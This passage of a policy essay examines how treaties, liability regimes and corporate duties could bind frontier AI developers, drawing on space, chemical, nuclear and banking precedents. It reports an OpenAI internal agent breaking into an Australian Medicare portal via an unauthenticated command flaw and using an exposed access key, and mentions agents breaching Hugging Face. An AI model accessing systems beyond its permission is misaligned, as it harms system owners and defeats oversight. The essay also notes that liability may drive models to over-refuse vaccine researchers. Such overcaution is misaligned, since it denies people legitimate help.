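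Under a similar AI treaty, the US government would have to pay Australia for damage caused by an OpenAI agent and then try to recover the money from OpenAI. This would give Washington a financial reason to supervise developers, which it lacks today.

The comparison fails partly because a rocket is easy to see and takes off from one place, while a model can run in data centres in five countries at once for a customer in a sixth. If someone in Brazil downloads a copy of Kimi K3 and misuses it, it is hard to say whether China "launched" it. Governments also accepted unlimited liability for private spaceflight when the industry barely existed. The US government would now be accepting it for some of the country's most valuable companies, and a $5 trillion disaster would cost about a sixth of annual US output.

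### Inspecting a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds companies through national law. Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Article VI covers legitimate industry. For example, phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare its production through its government, and above 200 tonnes, international inspectors can visit at five days' notice.

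An AI version would need something to count in place of tonnes, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, points out that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months, and that one Taiwanese company dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore find the large data centres and check what developers had declared. But unlike a chemist, who can identify a substance from a sample, inspectors couldn't tell what a model can do by counting chips. They would have to test the model itself, and experts disagree about which results should count as dangerous.

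The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has 193 member states and has studied how AI could make chemical weapons easier to design. Sofi (2026) complains in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that it still cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results. He wants developers to submit their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. This is a more modest demand than a limit on training, and governments could agree to it before they agree on what a safe result looks like. Leaked results could help a weapon-maker, but the chemical inspectors already work under detailed confidentiality rules.

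In 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges all states to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control "related materials". That term includes technology on a country's own control list that could be used to design such weapons. If the United States listed a model's weights for this reason, it would arguably have a duty to secure them, even without a new treaty. However, each state decides which measures are appropriate, and the committee that reviews states' reports cannot penalise anyone. The resolution also does not cover an AI system that escapes control without building a weapon.

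### Liability that follows the reactor

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 go furthest towards putting a duty on the company itself. The operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if nobody was careless, and victims cannot sue its suppliers instead. Courts in the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and other members must enforce their judgments. The operator must carry insurance or another form of security. If that falls short, the state pays the difference, up to the operator's limit. Members of the amended Paris Convention must set the limit at €700 million or more. (The United States belongs to neither convention and relies mainly on its own insurance pool.)

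For AI, the developer would take the operator's place. A family in Nairobi would know whom to sue, would not have to prove negligence and could count on some insurance. But they might have to sue in California if the treaty defined the place of the accident as where the model was trained or run.

A reactor also has a single operator, while a cloud company, a business customer and a programmer who retrains the model may all share control of an AI agent. Making the developer pay for everything is simple for victims, but a careless customer then pays nothing unless the developer can recover the money from it. The sums are also tiny, since €700 million is less than 0.02 per cent of $5 trillion.

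Such treaties protect people only if both their own country and the country where the accident happens have joined. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the foreign farmers who had to destroy their crops.

### What states already owe each other

The United States has some duties to other countries even without a new treaty. A private company's conduct generally does not count as the state's unless the state directs or controls it. But a state must take reasonable steps to prevent private activity within its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states, a duty known as due diligence.

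The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for mines that killed 44 British sailors. It was not proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

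Later rulings made the duty more demanding. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the ICJ said that a state must both adopt rules for private operators and enforce them with some vigilance. The following year, an international tribunal advised that a state sponsoring a deep-seabed mining company is not automatically liable for damage, but that riskier activities require more care and new scientific knowledge can raise the standard. In July 2025 the ICJ advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies' greenhouse-gas emissions.

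These authorities suggest that the United States must have reasonable rules for dangerous AI work and must enforce them. California's and New York's statutes would count in its favour, since international law treats the acts of a US state as acts of the United States. Congress would weaken the US position if it overrode those laws and put nothing in their place. If American officials learned that an AI agent was inside another country's computers, the Corfu case would support a duty to warn that country.

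The duty has limits that matter for AI. Most of the cases concern physical harm such as pollution, and governments disagree about whether the duty extends to cyberspace. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific due-diligence rule for it. A state also only has to take reasonable steps, so a disaster doesn't by itself prove a breach. Finally, a court needs jurisdiction to hear the case, and the United States withdrew its general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it.

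### Respect without obligation

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, address companies directly. Under them, a company should avoid infringing people's rights wherever it operates, even where local law is weaker. It should identify and prevent harm it might cause, and help remedy harm it does cause. Before testing a model on the open internet, a frontier developer would therefore need to consider whether the model might injure people abroad.

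The principles create no new legal obligations, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring them. Complainants can use related guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its members, including the United States and Australia, run offices that hear complaints about multinational companies and offer mediation, which the company may refuse. France went further in 2017 by requiring its largest companies to publish and follow a plan for preventing serious abuses. States have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights at the United Nations since 2014, but the drafts mostly specify laws for governments to pass.

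### The agent that would not take no for an answer

In June 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, OpenAI asked an internal agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

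There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The dates below come mainly from emails and texts tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

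| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a weakness |
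| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Prime Minister Albanese was angry about the delay, and the company later conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. After OpenAI reported the breach, the government took nine days to tell his office, so faster reporting by developers will achieve little unless officials read the reports and pass them on promptly.

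Australia also depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially said that the agents' interactions with three other Australian websites seemed "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics.

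### What Australia could demand

Australia's hacking laws cover conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so they could apply to OpenAI even if it acted from overseas. As in the Hugging Face case, the difficulty is proving intent. Prosecutors would have to show that the company meant to gain access and knew it had no permission. Australian law lets them prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture tolerated the offence. This might help, but only if OpenAI had ignored earlier break-ins.

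Nobody has tried. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a strange reason, since the victim was the government and the prime minister had announced the break-in from New York. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members must help each other obtain electronic evidence for criminal investigations. Without such an investigation, Australia could not use the convention to ask the United States to secure OpenAI's logs.

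A claim that the United States had broken its own duty would be weak. Albanese called the direct consequences minor, whereas the duty of due diligence covers only serious harm, and there is no sign that American officials knew about the agent in June. A claim over a second incident would be stronger, because the US government now knows that developers' agents break into foreign systems. Australia could then ask what the US had done to stop them, and demand compensation and a promise to prevent a repeat. Australia would need US consent to take the matter to the ICJ.

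Australia has practical power over OpenAI because the company wants to do business there. For example, the government can make it harder to get data centres approved. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach increased scrutiny of such projects.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by government agencies, though he didn't publish its findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise developers for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models. This offence wouldn't require proof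 of intent. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

None of this is binding yet. The recommendation on reporting is that officials "consider" a mandatory rule, and it has no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027, and until then companies decide for themselves what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

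### Where the talks stand

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day, but a signatory is not bound until it ratifies. Parties must apply the convention to their own public bodies, but for private companies they may instead take "other appropriate measures", which leaves them a great deal of choice. The convention exempts national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. An agent like the one in the Medicare case would be covered only if its testing could interfere with those rights, as a break-in that exposed patients' records probably would.

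On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The briefing created no duties, but the Council could use the power it used in Resolution 1540 to order every state to regulate AI developers. The United States and China can each veto such an order, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

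The United States and China have been talking to each other instead. At a White House summit in September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

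The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what those would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

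None of these published commitments puts a duty on a developer. The incident channel could still help if a model were spreading across borders, but governments can share only the incidents they know about, and no federal law yet requires American developers to report such incidents to the US government.

Most detailed plans for a treaty that would place duties on developers have come from researchers. Llerena proposed a global regime with stricter rules for riskier systems, compulsory safety measures, and ways to inspect developers, hear complaints and enforce the rules. He also cites nuclear experts who warn against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency because AI and nuclear technology are so different.

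### If the developer moves, or its government won't act

Shipowners can choose their regulator by choosing where to register their ships. They register over two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, mostly without being based there. An AI developer could similarly move its legal home to a country that has not joined the relevant treaty.

Moving a developer's work abroad would be harder than moving its registration, because few countries have enough computing power and the United States controls exports of the best chips. A treaty could follow space law and make a state responsible for data centres on its territory as well as for companies registered there. The United States would then still be responsible for a developer that was incorporated in a tax haven but trained its models in Texas. Renting computers abroad would remain a loophole if the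 host country stayed out of the treaty.

The more serious problem is a home state that refuses to act. A treaty cannot bind the United States or China without its consent, and either could later withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. A home government may also take the company's side. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

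Other countries may not be able to collect fines from the company either. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award compensation, but they generally refuse to collect foreign fines. If OpenAI had no assets in Australia, it could ignore a penalty from the planned regulator, though doing business there afterwards would be hard.

A treaty can reach companies whose governments refuse to join it. Under a 1992 convention on oil pollution, member countries must check that large tankers using their ports carry insurance for spills, wherever the tankers are registered. A shipowner in a country that never joined must still buy the insurance to deliver oil to a member.

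A group of countries could do the same with AI by letting a developer sell there only if it carried insurance, admitted inspectors and reported incidents anywhere in the world. The rule would have to cover internal models, since OpenAI was not selling the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Australia, with about 27 million people, could not impose such terms alone because a developer might leave. It would be very expensive for a developer to leave the European Union, Britain, Japan and Australia together. These countries would still have little hold over a company that gave its model away and sold nothing there.

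## Whether companies are the right bearers of security responsibilities

Every plan to make developers carry insurance, admit inspectors or report incidents gives private companies part of the job of keeping people safe. Many critics think that job belongs to governments. Their arguments often conflate duty with discretion. A company with a duty has to do what somebody else defines and checks, while a company with discretion decides for itself which dangers matter, how much risk is acceptable and when it has done enough.

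In other industries, governments have divided security responsibilities between themselves and companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the kind of attack a nuclear plant must be able to defeat and stages mock attacks to test the guards. The plant's operator hires the guards and decides where to put them. The operator does not have to be ready for an attack by an enemy state, because defending the country is the government's job.

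| Industry (United States) | What the government decides | What the company must do | What the company decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear operators | The attack a plant must withstand | Guard the plant | How to deploy the guards |
| Airlines | Who may not fly | Send in passengers' details, lock cockpit doors | Very little |
| Chemical plants, 2007 to 2023 | Which plants are high-risk, and 18 security standards | Write and follow a security plan | Which measures to use |
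| Banks | Which crimes take priority, and the parts of a compliance programme | Check customers, report suspicious transactions | What looks suspicious |
| Frontier developers under California's SB 53 | The topics a safety framework must cover | Publish and follow a framework | How much risk is acceptable |

California lets AI developers make the one decision that the government reserves at a nuclear plant. An objection to company discretion is therefore an objection to current AI laws, and may even be an argument for stricter ones.

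### Nobody elected them

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon, but argues that the company should not have been the one to set them. When it limits what the armed forces may do with a critical technology, he argues, it makes policy for almost 350 million Americans who cannot vote it out. He thinks its good intentions make this worse, because a company that claims to act for everyone is doing the legislature's job, while an oil company that lobbies for fracking is plainly one interest among many.

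Supporters of the Pentagon make a similar case. Leamer (2026) points out that companies had no veto over the military use of radar, jet engines or GPS. The America First Policy Institute's *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That’s a problem* argues that only people accountable to Americans should have such power. Friedman objected for the same reason to executives spending other people's money on the public good.

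The best reply is in Rozenshtein's *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), although he shares much of the worry. He would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. But he thinks a company may refuse to sell on terms it finds objectionable, and the government may then buy from somebody else. He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine that a president they like is in office in 2029 and xAI refuses to support civil-rights enforcement. He argues that Congress should write the rules for both sides. A statute would replace the company's discretion with a duty, so the legitimacy objection supports passing one.

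Refusing to sell is harmless only if the buyer has alternatives. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so if all of them refused, the effect would be close to a veto.

The objection also assumes that the relevant public is American. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the pathogen may kill people in Nairobi, who cannot vote for Congress either. Congress has a much better claim than a company's board to decide what risks Americans should run, but its claim to decide for everyone else is weaker. This gives a developer some justification for keeping a safeguard against biological weapons even if its own government wants it removed.

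### Who knows what

Hegseth has argued that the government, not the vendor, should determine lawful military use, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. This position rests on a practical objection as well as a constitutional one. A developer has no intelligence service, so it cannot know which group is trying to buy laboratory equipment or what a foreign hacking unit plans to steal next. An article in Small Wars Journal dismisses Anthropic's restrictions as "risk management dressed as moral philosophy".

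Intelligence agencies cannot tell from outside what an unreleased model can do. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 by watching how people used its own product. Companies miss things too, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The nuclear arrangement suits this division of knowledge. Officials could describe the hackers that a developer must be able to keep out, and the developer, which knows its own systems, could design the defences and let officials test them. Anthropic has said that a company cannot by itself protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. Under the nuclear rule, a company shouldn't have to do so alone, and the government would owe it some help.

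### Marking their own work

Even a well-informed company will be tempted to interpret its duties to suit its revenue. An essay in Common Dreams, written before Anthropic's shares went on sale, objects to relying on "the self-judgment of a handful of business executives". It argues that long-term computing contracts reward a company for never pausing, and that once pension funds own the shares, millions of investors will share the company's interest in speed. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) warns against trusting either party to the military dispute.

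Aviation supports this objection. Until 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers at American airports. They earned nothing from careful searches and lost customers to long queues, and most hired contractors who paid very low wages. In the late 1990s, Congress's auditors found that screener turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent a year.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave airport screening to a new federal agency, which had no profits to protect. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover testers had got fake weapons or explosives past federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests may have been harder than the earlier tests of private screeners, so the results don't show that the government was worse. But removing the conflict of interest didn't make the screening good, and in both periods it took outside testers to expose the failures.

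An AI company has less room to interpret a precise duty in its own favor. But it still has a conflict of interest, because it usually runs the tests and reports the results. Outside evaluators need access to the model, and someone other than the developer should decide whether they keep their jobs.

### An excuse for governments

Gantt's most interesting argument is that a company's restrictions may stop the public from getting a law. He thinks they can create an illusion of protection, which is more dangerous than having none. In the 1970s, a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, people were outraged, and Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, he says, nobody would have held a hearing.

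Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, describe nine closed forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held in 2023, at which technology executives had extraordinary access to senators. The resulting report emphasised funding, and bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. The episode shows that executives had the senators' attention, but it does not show that senators failed to legislate because companies had promised to behave.

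Voluntary practice has also led to legislation, as when California and New York made safety frameworks compulsory. The White House accord of September 2026 is a better example for Gantt's argument, since a president who opposes pre-emptive regulation can now cite an agreement the companies have signed.

A legislature that imposes a duty has at least acted, but it can still use the duty to hand companies work that it doesn't want to pay for, as Congress did with banks.

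### Careless rivals and small ones

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company dropped its pause pledge because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Gantt. A government could make the same argument against binding its own companies while China's remain unbound. People on opposite sides use this argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, a joint statement, says that America is in an AI race it must not lose, and concludes that the Pentagon should not blacklist one of the country's best AI companies.

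The Common Dreams essay replies that states solve problems of this kind with agreements, monitoring and enforcement. It cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which rivals negotiated during the Cold War, and adds that licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. The licensing argument is convincing for aviation but much less so for nuclear power. American regulators approved no new reactor for more than thirty years before 2012, although high building costs and cheap gas had a lot to do with that.

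As with the proposed federal rules, the objection applies mainly to duties to delay or withhold a model. Guarding model weights, by contrast, protects a country's lead, because anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it.

Duties may also protect big companies from smaller competitors. In *Diffusion of the Unproven*, a master's thesis on the global rules against money laundering, Looney (2012) argues that private firms have used compliance requirements to strengthen their position and keep smaller firms out. If a proper safety programme costs $50 million a year, for example, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $500 million.

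The state laws exempt smaller companies, which spares them this burden but leaves a gap in supervision. If the government tested every company's models at public expense, it would remove much of the burden without creating that gap. Some of the burden should remain, because a company that cannot afford to guard a dangerous model shouldn't train one. Likewise, few people complain that nuclear rules are unfair to start-ups.

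### Why developers and not taxpayers?

Answering the objections does not explain why a developer should pay for safety at all, when the state could fund it as it funds the army.

The most obvious reason to give developers security duties is that they create the danger and profit from it. If taxpayers pay to contain the risk, they subsidise the company's owners. A developer's duty is therefore stronger than a bank's duty to fight money laundering, since the bank did not commit the crime that produced the money. Chip makers, cloud companies and customers also profit from frontier models, so they may have duties under the same argument.

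Developers can also prevent harm that nobody else can. Before a model's release, only its developer can retrain it, strengthen its safeguards or withhold it. If the developer publishes the weights, it gives up most of that power, so its duty has to apply before publication.

A company might answer that it lacks the means to supervise thousands of agents. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Pettit considers a carmaker that similarly says it cannot police its staff. He replies that a company with the resources to set up proper controls is able to behave well, and that needing more time can excuse the first or second failure but not a long run of them. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then by Pettit's reasoning the company can no longer be excused for needing more time.

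The third reason comes from limited liability, the rule in company law that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The Common Dreams essay calls this a privilege that the state grants on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does. Nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe, so the state should regulate before the harm occurs.

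This view has some historical support. Until the mid-nineteenth century, founders of a corporation needed a charter from the Crown, Parliament or an American legislature, and they normally got one only if its activity would clearly benefit the public, according to The Hedgehog Review (2019). LPE Project quotes a North Carolina judge who in 1805 found it "difficult to conceive of a corporation established for merely private purposes". Ciepley, in *Beyond Public and Private*, sees even today's corporations as "franchise governments", privately organised and financed but dependent on the state for their legal personality and their authority over the people inside them. He argues that they need their own rules because they are neither simply public nor simply private.

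The rival theory treats a corporation as a web of contracts between people who chose to deal with each other. This explains quite well why a bank can collect only from the company's assets, since the bank agreed to that limit and charged interest for the risk. But it cannot explain why the same limit applies to strangers harmed by the company. In the earlier example, an investor holds $100,000 of stock in a trillion-dollar developer. If the developer's model did $5 trillion of damage and shareholders had to cover it in proportion to their holdings, she could owe up to $500,000 on top of her lost investment. The law instead limits her loss to her investment, although the victims never agreed to that limit.

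In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay in this way. A legislature that finds their proposal too drastic can keep limited liability and attach conditions to it. But today anyone can form a company by filing a form and paying a fee, and a bakery gets the same protection as an AI developer. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic promised nothing about catastrophes in exchange for limited liability. The argument shows that a legislature may impose a duty, not that the companies already have one.

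### Can a company be to blame?

Moral duties need somebody to hold them, and philosophers disagree about whether a company counts. List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. Part of their case is a puzzle about voting. Imagine three directors who will delay a model only if it is dangerous and its safeguards are too weak:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Should we delay? |
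| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, a board that simply counts votes is not, because it finds that the model is dangerous and badly safeguarded and then releases it. To make sense to anyone who deals with it, the board must overrule a majority on one of the questions and so take a position that no mechanical count of its members' opinions could have produced. Pettit concludes that companies form views of their own. He thinks people can fairly blame them because they can also make promises and judge right from wrong.

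Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, accepts for the sake of argument that groups can be agents but denies that a whole large corporation can be one. Volkswagen's managers and engineers fitted diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests, while the people who installed windscreens or served lunch knew nothing about it. He compares these workers to the enslaved crew of a pirate ship, who scrub the deck while three pirates decide to turn south, and he attributes the turn to the pirates alone. He would blame the leaders and stop prosecuting companies.

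Pettit would hold individuals responsible too, but he points out that they often have decent excuses, such as not knowing the effects of what they did or fearing for their jobs. If nobody could blame the company, people could incorporate to do profitable harm and mostly get away with it. Strudler answers that the company's money can still go to the victims, because shareholders accept that risk when they invest.

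Both views would make the company pay, and both allow for damages, insurance and licences, so the dispute matters mainly for criminal charges against the company itself. Strudler's argument also depends on employees having no say in what their leaders do, which is less true of frontier developers than of carmakers. OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate its chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's employees can vote on a few important matters. Still, a researcher who works on coding tools may know as little about a failed bioweapons test as a Volkswagen cook knew about exhaust emissions.

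### Fifty years of banks against money launderers

Banks have had a public-security duty long enough for researchers to study whether it works. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them keep records on their customers and report cash transactions above $10,000. Later rules made them report suspicious activity, and after 2001 they also had to look for terrorists' money. The duty now covers eleven kinds of business, including casinos and jewellers, according to a reform proposal from FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that runs the system. Each business must have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The government must update its published list of priorities at least every four years.

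Complying with rules against money laundering has become more work for businesses, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024). American businesses filed just over 60,000 reports of suspicious activity in 1996, 280,000 in 2002 and 3.6 million in 2022. A widely cited survey put the worldwide cost of complying with all financial-crime rules at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion two years earlier.

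Anti-money-laundering rules appear to recover very little criminal money. A 2011 United Nations estimate suggests that authorities capture 0.2 per cent of it, and the highest estimate that Judge and Kashyap cite is 1.1 per cent. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for every dollar recovered. Pol acknowledges in his abstract, which Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021) reprints, that the data are poorly validated.

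Seizures are also a bad measure, as Judge and Kashyap point out, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists, and a system that deterred every criminal would seize nothing. Other evidence is more favourable. In a survey of staff at six federal agencies, 72 per cent had used the banks' reports to help with existing cases. In more than 83 per cent of the criminal cases that the tax service recently recommended for prosecution, the main suspect appeared in a related report, though with so many reports on file, some would have appeared in one by chance. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the system is clearly better than nothing but far less effective than it could be.

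The steep rise in reports may be partly the result of over-compliance. Let *p* be the chance that a transaction is criminal, *F* the penalty for failing to report a criminal one, and *c* the cost of filing a report. A bank that cares only about money will file whenever:

*p* × *F* > *c*

Suppose the penalty for failing to report a crime is $1 million and filing a report costs $500. The bank will then report anything with more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of being criminal. Of the reports right at that threshold, 1,999 in 2,000 concern innocent people. If the penalty were ten times larger, the bank would report transactions a tenth as likely to be criminal. The law also protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file, so they have little reason to hold back. Judge and Kashyap could not tell how much of the growth in reports came from defensive filing and how much from more fraud or better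 detection. But when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the reform, he complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork", according to FinCEN.

Banks can also protect themselves by turning customers away. Many have closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and of charities that work in dangerous countries, because one bad customer could cost them more than all the others bring in.

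An AI developer could do the same by training its models to refuse. If it faces a huge fine for helping one terrorist and no penalty for turning away a thousand vaccine researchers, it will make the model refuse almost any question about viruses. Regulators could reduce this by checking for needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, and by letting developers give verified scientists wider access.

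At first, excessive reporting should be less of a problem for AI incidents than it is in banking. American officials receive nearly 10,000 reports of suspicious financial activity a day, whereas a small office could read everything that half a dozen frontier developers sent it. The volume could grow quickly if developers let software file the reports. Officials should also tell companies which reports were useful. Congress asked for banks to get more of this feedback in its 2021 reform, fifty years after it first required them to report.

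Officials also never agreed on what the bank rules were for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked people who work on the rules across the European Union about their purpose. They variously said it was to reduce money laundering, fight drugs, confiscate assets, stop tax evasion or simply comply with international recommendations. AI regulators would do better to choose a few things they can count, such as thefts of model weights and agents that escape from tests, because catastrophes are too rare to measure a policy by.

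Criminals also adapt to the rules. When American regulators watched banks more closely, some money laundering moved to money-transfer businesses, and Congress had to extend the rules to them in 1994. The IRS still supervises those businesses poorly. People who want to misuse AI can likewise switch from a well-guarded commercial model to one whose weights anyone can download, so strict duties on a few American companies will achieve less if nobody addresses the alternatives.

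Legislators also tend not to update thresholds. The $10,000 limit for cash reports has not changed since 1970, when that sum was worth more than $80,000 in today's money, so the rule now covers many transactions Congress never had in mind. The computing threshold in the state AI laws is fixed too. As computing gets cheaper, it will cover a growing number of ordinary models, while better training methods may allow a dangerous model to fall below it.
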